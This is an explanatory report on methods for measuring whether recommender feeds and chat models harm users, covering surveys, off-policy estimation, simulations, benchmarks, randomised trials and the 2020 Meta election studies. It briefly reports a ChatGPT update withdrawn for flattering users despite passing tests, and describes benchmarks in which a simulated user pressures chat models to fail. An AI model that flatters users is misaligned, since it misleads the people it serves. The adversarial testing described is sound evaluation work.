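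The researchers then asked about a shutdown covering all participating students at the same university. On average, users were now willing to pay $24 for a TikTok shutdown and $6 for an Instagram shutdown. Including students who didn't use the apps raised the averages to $43 and $9. Among users who wanted a shutdown, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. Only 5% of students would have preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

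It is hard to say how many users are trapped, because the answers vary with the question. In the payment exercise, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The first question was about a month without the app on one campus, and the second was about a world without it. College students may also feel more pressure to keep up with their friends than older users do. Even so, the change from wanting $55 to offering $24 shows how much the value of an app can depend on the baseline. A company that knew only that its users would demand money to leave could wrongly conclude that they were glad to have the app.

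### When engagement is a fair guide

Engagement costs almost nothing to record, covers every user and produces far more data than surveys. It is also hard to fake at scale without bots, because people would have to spend time using an app they don't like, whereas they can easily give a survey a false answer. Engagement often tracks value too, since people tend to abandon dull programmes and return to good ones.

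In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very good at hooking the viewer's impulsive self and all of it has roughly equal value per item. Suppose a clip never has more than a 10% chance of hooking the viewer, and the average clip is always worth between 1.5 and 1.7. If the best possible feed would give her sessions of ten clips, worth about 10 in total, their theorem implies that she would lose at most about 2.2 of that with the feed that maximises engagement. An app for piano lessons might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes lessons, gossip and insults probably does not.

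Surveys can help a company find out which case applies. They produce too little data to rank every post, but they can show whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably good but hard to leave. The company can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with its logs. The viewer in the thirty-clip session would report that she had wanted only ten. But reducing this regret should not become the goal, because a feed that nobody opened would cause no regret. Ratings given right after a session may also reward whatever pleased the user at the time, a problem shared by chat models tuned on user approval.

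Users' responses to product changes provide further evidence. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably not staying by choice. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably appeals more to impulse.

Long-term retention, the share of users still coming back months later, provides information that session length doesn't. In the model, the reflective self always decides whether to open the app but doesn't always decide when to close it. If an update lengthens sessions while fewer people return, it has therefore probably made the app harder to leave without making it better. A two-week test might detect the longer sessions but miss the drop in retention, because people may take months to give up on an app.

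Retention also fails to measure benefit in a collective trap, where people keep using a product because others do, even though they would be better off if everyone stopped. A student who opens Instagram every day because her friends are there would count as a success by both session length and retention, and she might truthfully say in a survey that she enjoyed that day's visit. To find out whether she would be better off without Instagram, an auditor would have to compare her life now with her life if she and her friends all left.

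## Predicting effects before release

Before releasing a feature, a company can forecast its effects, even though it can't yet compare people's lives with and without it. A good forecast may help the company stop a harmful version before it reaches anyone. The methods range from filling in a template to running thousands of conversations between a chat model and a program that simulates a user.

### Written impact assessments

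The simplest method is for informed people to write down what they expect. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on how to do this. An organisation starts with much the same information as in a scope statement, plus details of the system's data and models. It then lists the benefits and harms it can reasonably foresee, including those from failures and misuse, along with measures to address them. Someone approves the resulting document, and the organisation later reviews it. ISO/IEC supplies a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

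Assessments usually cover only the effects their writers thought of, often without estimating how large those effects will be. The video app's staff could all agree that a new version "may affect sleep" even if some expected a loss of two minutes and others two hours. People also misjudge effects they know firsthand. Experienced software developers, for example, wrongly predicted that AI tools would speed up their work. An auditor can make an assessment easier to check by asking for a number, a baseline and a date, as in "After a month, viewers aged 13 to 17 will sleep 5 to 15 minutes less than they would with the current version."

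### Re-weighting logged data

A company that already runs a feed has a log of what it showed people and how they responded. From this log, an analyst can estimate how an untried ranking would have done, which is called off-policy estimation. The analyst gives a response more weight if the new ranking would have shown that clip more often, and less weight if it would have shown it less often:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ (p_new / p_old) × outcome

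Here n is the number of rows in the log. For each row, p_old is the probability that the old ranking would show that viewer that clip, and p_new is the probability under the new ranking. In this invented log, the outcome is 1 if the viewer said the next day that the clip had been worth watching, and 0 if not.

| Clip shown | p_old | p_new | Weight | Outcome | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
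| Piano lesson | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Prank | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Prank | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The old ranking's average was 2/3, or 0.67. The last column adds up to 2.25, so the estimate for the new ranking is 2.25/3, or 0.75. The new ranking does better because it shows more piano lessons, but with only three rows, the difference could easily be luck.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the new ranking differs greatly from the old one. If the old ranking had shown the piano lesson only once in a thousand times, the lesson's weight would be 500, and one viewer's answer could decide the result. If the old ranking had never shown the lesson, the log would contain nothing to re-weight. Many feeds put the highest-scoring clip first, so a company may have to add some randomness before it can use its log this way.

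Harm that builds up over a viewer's evening is even harder to estimate, because the weights multiply. An evening of twenty piano lessons would have a weight of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and one of twenty pranks about 0.003. The estimate would then depend on a few very unusual evenings.

The log can also be misleading. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out that people may have ignored an item only because they never saw it, and that items at the top of a list attract attention whether or not they are relevant. Re-weighting the log also cannot estimate an effect on sleep if the company never recorded anyone's sleep.

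### Short-term stand-ins for long-term effects

A surrogate outcome is an early result that stands in for a later one. Companies want surrogates because they rarely wait six months to judge an update. The analyst estimates how the early result relates to the later one from earlier trials that measured both, then uses that relationship to predict the later result for the new version.

Suppose that in past trials of the video app, versions that reduced viewers' sleep by an hour a night in the first month raised their PHQ-9 depression scores by two points at six months. If a new version reduces their sleep by fifteen minutes a night, we would forecast that their scores will rise by half a point.

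That forecast assumes the new version affects depression only through sleep. If it also replaces friends' videos with strangers', viewers may become lonelier, and their scores may rise by more than half a point even though the sleep data look the same. Showing that people who sleep badly are more often depressed is not enough either, because depression can cause insomnia. An auditor should therefore check a surrogate against several past changes of different kinds before relying on it.

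Using the long-term outcome directly would avoid these problems, and researchers have tried to build recommenders that optimise satisfaction or retention. But De Pasquale and colleagues note that data on these outcomes are sparse and arrive late.

### Models of the loop between user and feed

De Pasquale and colleagues use pairs of equations to describe how a feed and its users change each other. For the user, the equations are:

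next state = f(current state, recommended content)

behaviour = g(current state, recommended content)

A user's state might be her tastes or opinions, and her behaviour might be her clicks. Similar equations describe the recommender and the people who make the content. Since the user's clicks change the recommender's state, and its recommendations change hers, a modeller can run the equations forward to forecast both states.

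For example, suppose pranks make up 20% of what a viewer wants to watch. The feed overshoots her taste by a fifth, so it shows her 24% pranks, and by the next week her taste has moved halfway towards that, to 22%. If this continues for ten weeks, she will want 52% pranks. But if she gets tired of pranks instead, so that her taste for them falls by a tenth each week rather than rising by a tenth, she will want only 7% after ten weeks.

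The forecast depends entirely on how she responds to seeing more pranks, which the modeller had to assume. Unless someone has measured that response, a model like this is a poor guide to what will happen, but it shows that the response is worth measuring. It can also show that a remedy will wear off. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a one-time correction to a feed may fail because the loop keeps running and can bring the imbalance back.

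### Simulated users

Researchers can also test a recommender on simulated users, as in the earlier simulation of drifting tastes. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tests a feed with two modules. One promotes engagement, gaining a point when a user accepts a recommendation and losing one when the user rejects it. The other discourages long sessions, gaining a point when the user avoids content and losing one for prolonged use.

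Each simulated user chooses between looking after their well-being, doing nothing much and using the feed. They value each action partly by habit and partly by planning ahead:

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

A user with a low β acts mostly out of habit. Brief use can turn into prolonged use, which has bad after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

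When the feed was designed only for engagement, most users who found most of its content addictive became "addicted", meaning they kept choosing short-term rewards over the best long-term plan. Users who found little of it addictive gradually left. Adding the module that discouraged long sessions led more users to balance the feed with healthy activities, but many eventually left. The most stable version updated both modules after every interaction. It greatly reduced addiction, and the researchers report that it did so without sacrificing engagement.

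This result shows that the design can work if real people resemble the simulated users. It also revealed, before anyone had paid for a trial, that the simpler version drove simulated users away. A design that fails even on simulated users who were supposed to benefit from it probably shouldn't go to real ones. The result can't show that long sessions harm people, because the researchers wrote that harm into the program. Nor can it show how many real people resemble the simulated ones, who have no friends on the platform and don't respond to what a post is about.

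*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested its simulation's predictions on people. Its theory assumes that people click more on articles near the top of a list and prefer articles from their own political side, and that people with extreme views are more likely to like or share articles. If a platform ranks news separately for each side and moves articles up when they get likes and shares, users with extreme views should push extreme articles up their side's list, where users with more moderate views will click on them.

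The researchers first measured these habits in 432 Americans. For each of four topics, participants saw ten articles about one event in random order, clicked on one, and reported whether they would like or share it on social media. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. About half of the people with extreme views said they would like or share the article they read, compared with 30–40% of everyone else.

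In the simulated rankings, a click added 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share added 1 + η. These amounts were multiplied by 1 − λ in the lists shown to political groups other than the reader's own. With λ = 0 and η = 0, everyone saw the same list and only clicks mattered. With λ = 1 and η = 100, the left, centre and right each had their own list, and a click followed by a like or share added as much popularity as 101 clicks alone. The simulation predicted that the second setting would make people's choices more extreme and more polarised on all four topics.

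A further 1,534 people used live rankings under the two settings. Under the second setting, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20% on both left and right. Across the four topics and two settings, the correlation between predicted and observed levels was 0.88 for both extremism and polarisation. One prediction, that polarisation would rise on gender policy, failed.

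The experiment provides much better evidence than the simulation alone, but it tested the theory under favourable conditions. Both groups came from the same recruitment site and used the same artificial page, where they had to click on one of ten articles. A correlation of 0.88 means that predictions and results tended to rise and fall together, but they could still have differed in size. The experiment also tested personalisation and the reward for sharing only in combination, so the evidence for their separate effects still comes from simulation. It measured only what people clicked on, so finding out whether the articles changed their opinions or left them worse off would require another study.

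### Test suites for chat models

A chat model writes new text rather than ranking a fixed set of items, so developers usually test it by giving it prompts and scoring its replies. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which contains 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions of a good life. Some questions have correct answers. For the others, language models acting as experts score the replies, and may judge financial advice for its effect on character and meaning as well as on finances. HumaneBench tests whether a model follows principles of humane technology, including when it is instructed to disregard them.

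*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) draws on both of these and 24 other benchmarks to produce 809 tests, 460 for helpful behaviours and 349 for harmful ones. Each test has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. One language model plays the user for six turns, trying to make the chat model fail, and another judges the conversation. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the chat model to choose. On the third turn, the learner mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. The chat model passes if it still encourages the learner to weigh up the options.

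Ten leading models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority view matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance.

The 53.1% is useful for comparing models under the same pressure, and a low score on one test gives a developer something specific to fix. Real users rarely set out to make a model fail, so the figure does not mean that these models harm people in almost half of ordinary conversations.

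The larger problem is that these suites score what a model writes without measuring how it affects the person reading it. If the model refuses to choose a course, the learner might think harder about what she wants, or she might miss the deadline. To find out whether high scores predict benefit, researchers would have to give people models with different scores and follow those people for months. Six turns are also too few to show whether someone will come to depend on a model. Good test results can be falsely reassuring. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users, even though it had passed the company's tests.

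### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night use

In April 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms began a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly clips telling viewers it was time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The platform expected the reminders to get people off the app.

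The forecast was wrong. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18% of the boosted group had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers estimate that late-night use almost doubled among people who received a reminder because of the boost.

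Their explanation is that the feed had been giving some viewers fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. The reminders entertained these viewers, and their responses gave the recommender new data about their tastes. After the boost ended, the recommender kept showing them a larger share of games, anime and sports, which tend to appeal to the same people as celebrity videos. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

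Random assignment makes the increase itself convincing. The explanation is less certain, and it accounts for the effect's persistence better than for the initial jump. In its favour, the categories most closely associated with celebrity videos generally gained the most space in the feed, while use of live streams, which the boosted ranking did not control, stayed the same. But viewers also became more likely to watch the clips they were offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more.

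This would have been hard to predict with most of the methods above. Few users would have seen the reminders without the boost, so the log would have contained little data to re-weight. The number of people who received a reminder would have been a misleading surrogate, since it rose as planned. A model of the loop could have predicted the increase, but only if the modeller had thought to treat a bedtime reminder as entertainment. A one-week randomised trial would have revealed the mistake but overstated the lasting effect, because the effect fell from about 14% in the first week to between 3.6% and 6.9% afterwards. Luo and colleagues warn that a short trial may instead understate changes that build up slowly, because it may end before the recommender has adapted.

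### Can anyone specify harm before real use?

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that some harms can't be fully specified outside real use, however good the test. An auditor can probe a traditional recommender's choices because it selects from existing items. A personalised chat assistant writes something new each time, and its tone and assumptions change with what it remembers about the user. An auditor who tests it with an empty memory therefore doesn't see how it behaves with its regular users.

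Cha adds that the same reply can affect people differently, even within one demographic group, and can affect the same person differently over time. Someone might enjoy an assistant's suggestions of food from her own culture but later see them as stereotyping.

Cha objects that letting the assistant learn what each user finds harmful would place the greatest burden on people whose views differ most from the system's defaults. They would receive more bad replies, have to correct them more often, and reveal more about themselves by doing so. Cha would instead let users flag harm during a conversation, explain it if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions of harm that other users have written.

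This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof that an assistant is harmless. The bedtime campaign suggests that part of the argument also applies to feeds, since a system that only selects videos changed in ways its makers hadn't expected. But Cha's argument covers only harms that users notice and report, and it excludes those that almost everyone recognises, such as slurs and abuse. Developers can test for many of these before release. They can also give the assistant an invented history with the user, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues allow for in new tests, although this does not replace months of real conversation.

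Users can't flag a harm they haven't noticed, such as a gradual loss of skill, and the harms they do flag have already happened. Testing before release can prevent some harms. If a chat model encourages a simulated teenager to hurt herself, the developer should hold it back, even if real teenagers would talk to it differently. Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because real teenagers may say things the testers never tried.

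Forecasts also help auditors decide what to measure. Before the bedtime campaign, an auditor could have listed three possibilities: viewers would go to sleep, they would stay to watch the celebrities, or the feed would adapt to their response and keep them up in later weeks. To tell these apart, the auditor would have needed at least two months of data on late-night use, the contents of the feed and sleep. Luo and colleagues had data on the first two but not on sleep, so nobody knows how much sleep, if any, viewers lost because of the campaign.

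## Measuring effects on real users

An outsider can study a feed without anyone's permission by opening an account and recording what appears. Only the company can keep a million randomly chosen users on an old version of it for a year. Other studies depend on users who agree to share their data, install software or change their habits for pay.

### Test accounts

Researchers use programs to run test accounts, also called sock puppets, that scroll, watch and like. They usually open several accounts, vary one thing between them and compare the resulting feeds. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) used this method on three platforms. Likes and viewing had the most influence on YouTube's homepage, while Reddit's depended almost entirely on which communities an account had joined.

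Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had a language model operate 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas and gave each one 80 accounts, which all followed the same instructions. Some of a persona's accounts displayed a different age, gender or location, so the researchers could estimate how X responded to that detail alone:

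effect of a detail = average content shown with it − average content shown without it, for the same persona

Test accounts can show what a feed serves in response to a given pattern of behaviour, but they can't show effects on people, such as lost sleep, because programs run them. They may also be unrealistic. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used new TikTok accounts that posed as minors, each with a single interest, and collected most of its data over ten days. Real teenagers have several interests and years of history.

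### Donated data

European users have a legal right to download the records that platforms hold on them, and can share them with researchers. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people who donate their records choose which platforms, kinds of data and dates to share. The records can include searches, viewing histories and private messages, and researchers can link them to the same person's survey answers or diagnosis. An auditor of the video app could compare donors' late-night viewing with their sleep.

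This design measures an association, such as the difference in sleep between heavy and light viewers, which can be a poor estimate of the app's effect. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) applied standard non-experimental methods to data from its own randomised trials, and the results were biased in unpredictable directions.

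Donors are also atypical. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only a third of those managed to, roughly 27% of the sample.

### Browser extensions

A browser extension can reorder or add posts as well as hide toxic ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used one to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months. Random assignment made it possible to estimate the effect of being given a new ranking instead of the platform's own. An auditor could use the same method to test a feed that no company has built, so it is the best way for an outsider to approximate the "best feasible feed" baseline.

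The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the trial probably understated the effects the rankings would have if a platform adopted them. The trial also couldn't show how creators would respond if every user's feed changed.

### Paying people to switch or stop

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They didn't need X's help, because every user could already choose between the two.

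To study the no-feed baseline, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election, and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. This design can show whether an app's current users would be better off without it for a while, but it leaves out anyone who wouldn't give up Facebook for $25 a week. Participants also spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, so the trial mostly compared using Facebook with using those apps.

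Most such evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned worldwide trial that follows pilots with 894 people in three countries.

### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of users from whom a company withholds changes so that it can compare them with everyone else. The group can be very large and include phone users, and its members don't need to know they are in it. The comparison measures the combined effect of every change since the holdout began, so it can reveal a decline too gradual to show up in tests of single updates. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends running holdouts continuously for at least 12 months.

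A holdout's baseline is only an older version of the app, and its logs record engagement. Even with a holdout of ten million people, the company won't learn anything about sleep unless it also asks both groups how they sleep.

### The effect of assignment and the effect on compliers

Some people in a trial don't do what the researchers ask. The effect of assignment compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, regardless of what they did. It is the right figure for predicting what an offer or a new default setting would do. To estimate the effect of actually using the feed, the auditor divides:

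effect on compliers = effect of assignment / difference between the groups in the share using the feed

In Gauthier and colleagues' trial, 85.38% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If the rest used the other feed, 85.38% of the algorithmic group and 14.62% of the chronological group used the algorithmic feed, a difference of 70.76 percentage points. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, being assigned to the algorithmic one shifted political attitudes by 0.124 standard deviations. The effect on compliers is then about 0.124/0.7076, or 0.175 standard deviations. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies the whole sample's compliance rate to one part of the sample. Gauthier and colleagues calculated the effect on compliers separately for each starting feed, and describe the results as very similar to the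 effects of assignment.

Dropping the people who disobeyed would spoil the random assignment, because someone who can give up the video app for a month probably had more self-control to begin with. Division avoids this problem if assignment affects people only through the feed they use and nobody does the opposite of what they are told. The first condition fails if the $150 itself makes participants happier. The result also doesn't measure the app's effect on viewers who tried to stop and couldn't, who may be the ones it harms most.

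### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| True difference (standard deviations) | People in each group |
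|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

The bottom two rows matter most for feeds, since the main effects in the extension and deactivation trials were between about 0.03 and 0.06. Non-compliance increases the number of people needed. If only 71% of people comply, an effect of 0.05 on compliers shrinks to 0.035 across the group, and the trial needs about 12,500 people in each group. Measuring people before the trial can reduce that number. If their earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores cuts it roughly in half.

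Small trials tend to miss real effects or exaggerate them. Suppose an auditor assigns 400 viewers to the video app and 400 to no app, and the app lowers well-being by 0.05. The trial has only about an 11% chance of finding a significant difference, and if it finds one, the estimate will be at least 0.14, nearly three times the true size.

"No significant effect" can mean that the effect is tiny or that the trial was too small to tell. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being among people who switched to the algorithmic feed. They estimated a worsening of 0.033, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 0.035 to a worsening of about 0.10. The result therefore doesn't rule out a harm larger than the 0.06 improvement that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook. An auditor should state in advance the smallest harm that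 would matter, and rule out such harm only if the whole interval lies below that level.

### People who drop out

Of the 16,823 people who completed Stray and colleagues' first survey, 9,386 kept the extension for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. Uneven dropout can make a comparison unfair even when people were assigned to groups at random.

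Lee bounds, which Gauthier and colleagues used, show how much uneven dropout could distort a result. Suppose 1,000 viewers keep the video app and 1,000 give it up. In the app group, 800 people reply to the final survey and 560 of them (70%) sleep well. In the other group, 760 reply and 570 of them (75%) sleep well. The auditor removes 40 people from the app group so that both groups have 760. The share of the remaining app group who sleep well is 68.4% if all 40 slept well and 73.7% if all 40 slept badly. The app reduces the share who sleep well by between 1.3 and 6.6 percentage points, provided that having the app never made anyone less likely to reply.

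These bounds cover only people who would reply whichever group they were assigned to, so they leave out a viewer too depressed to answer any survey. Preventing dropout is better. Allcott and colleagues, for example, paid people for the last survey even if they had gone back to the app.

### Answers shaped by knowing one's condition

People paid to quit Instagram for a study know that they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to. Allcott and colleagues reduced this risk by paying the control group $25 to deactivate for one week, so that everyone was in a study about deactivation. This weakened the comparison, because the trial measured only the effect of five extra weeks off Instagram.

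Stray and colleagues didn't tell participants which ranking they had. Re-ranking takes time, so they slowed the control group's feeds by the same amount. Otherwise people might have reacted to the wait instead of the posts. When researchers can't hide which version people have, they can use outcomes that depend less on participants' opinions, such as sleep recorded by a wristband.

### Effects on people outside the trial

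In a product market trap, quitting alone is worse than everyone quitting. The video app can also affect a teenager in other ways after she quits. She may see its clips on her friends' phones, be affected by their moods, or miss events her school announces only on the app. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that small effects in trials like these are compatible with large harm from mass adoption, since both groups live in a world the app has changed. He doesn't claim the harm is large, and he accepts that trials on individuals can guide one person's decision to quit.

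One fix is to assign whole schools instead of individual pupils. This requires a larger sample because pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ measures the resemblance. With 100 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 374 schools in each group. Researchers who expect mass adoption to have a large effect would need far fewer schools, about 24 in each group to detect a difference of 0.20.

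### Slow harm and changing platforms

Most trials of quitting social media last between one and three weeks. Felton imagines a girl who started using it young and got into the habit of comparing herself with influencers. That habit might change after three years away, but three weeks may do little. The benefit could also fade if she enjoys the novelty of quitting and then returns to her usual mood. Only a longer trial, or a short trial with a much later follow-up survey, could distinguish these possibilities.

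A platform is more likely to change during a long trial. If the video app replaces its ranking halfway through a six-month study, random assignment still makes the comparison fair, because the change reaches both groups at once. But the result is an average over two different feeds. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have altered its algorithm without their knowledge. An auditor can guard against this by running test accounts throughout the study to detect sudden changes, and by surveying people several times.

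Findings can also become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier test-account studies more than three years later. The earlier studies had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but the repeat found that watching videos did. The researchers also found that choosing a different metric could reverse a conclusion. They needed about nine person-months to get the old studies running again.

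### Harm that an average hides

Suppose the video app makes 1% of viewers severely depressed, lowering their well-being by two standard deviations. Average well-being falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, which would take about 39,000 people in each group to detect. If the auditor instead counts severe cases, and their share rises from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 people in each group are enough. The auditor should therefore choose a threshold for severe harm before the trial and count the people who cross it, as well as comparing averages.

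Detecting rarer harms requires far more people. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 people in each group to detect, which in practice means using a holdout group linked to medical records.

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. In Morosini and colleagues' audit, changing an account's apparent age, gender or location made almost no difference overall, but the same change increased some kinds of content for one persona and reduced them for another. To find such differences, an auditor can recruit extra people from groups at risk. But among twenty subgroups with no real effect, one will on average appear significant by chance, so the auditor should name the subgroups in advance. Allcott and colleagues found that the benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25, but they hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs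 to be confirmed in a new trial.

### Switching on and switching off

Removing a system doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted their political opinions, but switching others the opposite way did not. This may be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

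Other effects can also outlast the condition that produced them, so a design that switches the same people back and forth would confuse the effect of one condition with what remained of the other. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), TikTok test accounts made one search about mental health, and related videos kept appearing after the second day even when the accounts ignored them. Brookings (2026) describes an experiment in which people continued to use social media less after researchers stopped paying them to do so.

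Researchers can test the effect of quitting an app only on people who use it, and the effect of joining only on people who don't. A trial of quitting shows whether removing the app would help its current users. If quitting has no effect, the app may have been harmless, or its harm may have continued after people quit. To learn what joining does to people, researchers could pay those who have never used the app to delay joining, or a company could launch it first in randomly chosen towns.

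### The ethics of testing for harm

Paying an adult to stop using an app is usually easier to justify than giving someone a feed that researchers expect to be harmful. Gauthier and colleagues offered only settings that every X user could already choose, and got participants' consent. Telling people exactly which harm a study is looking for may change their answers, so researchers can list the possible effects at the start and explain the hypothesis at the end.

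Consent is harder to obtain for company data. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) reports an internal audit of a news app. The researchers used ordinary logs without asking readers for separate consent. They changed nobody's feed and published only totals. A company experiment that might worsen depression needs a higher standard, because it changes what happens to people. Donated messages also contain the words of friends who never agreed to take part.

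Test accounts avoid some of these problems, unless they deceive real people. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses a study in which 102 fake accounts befriended more than 8,000 Facebook users. The paper recommends ethics review and telling the people involved afterwards.

A trial that could hurt someone should have a stopping rule written before it starts. For example, an independent committee might check the results each month and end the trial if severe depression becomes much more common in one group. The rule has to account for repeated checks, since five checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire includes a question about thoughts of self-harm, so anyone who uses it should also have a plan for contacting people who report them.

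Children need the most protection, and they may also be at the greatest risk. Researchers normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) surveyed Chinese school pupils about harmful videos, after testing the questions on 50 of them for emotional safety. It then used simulated teenage accounts to see what the platforms recommended, so no child had to watch the videos for the study. Simulated accounts can show which videos reach children, but not how the videos affect them. Trials that delay or reduce children's use of the platforms can provide some of that evidence without exposing anyone to more of the feed.

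## What experiments on feeds have found

Most of the large experiments on feeds have been about politics. They usually measure affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Participants rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives her own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60 points. In the United States, the average gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the last few decades, according to Stray and colleagues.

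A wider gap is not obviously harmful. People sometimes have good reasons to think worse of a party, and researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation makes people more willing to support political violence. A few experiments also measured mood or well-being, which are closer to what most people mean by being better off.

Some experiments change how a feed orders or selects posts, while others take the whole product away. Instagram could make someone miserable for reasons unrelated to the order of the posts.

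### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments with outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. Stroud's own university, UT Austin, called the project the most comprehensive study to date of social media in American democracy in *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

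In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) asked whether ranking was making people more polarised. They moved randomly chosen participants to a chronological feed for three months and kept the others on the usual ranking for comparison. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

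On both platforms, the chronological feed contained more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Each had initially made up only about 3% of the feed. People also spent much less time on both platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over policy, or political knowledge.

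Two companion experiments changed Facebook's feed in other ways during the same three months. One removed reshares, which are posts that friends, groups or pages pass on from someone else, from participants' feeds. On Iyer's figures, this cut time on Facebook by about 5%, because the comparison group spent 73% more time there than the average American user and the group without reshares spent 64% more. This group also saw less political news, both reliable and unreliable, and their knowledge of the news fell by 0.07 standard deviations. Their polarisation did not change measurably.

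The other experiment tested the idea that feeds polarise people by showing them mostly posts from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that researchers cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in the study. Those users saw less uncivil language and more content from the other side, but none of eight preregistered measures of attitude changed detectably. Heavily one-sided feeds were also less common than the theory suggests. Only about a fifth of Facebook users got more than three-quarters of what they saw from like-minded sources.

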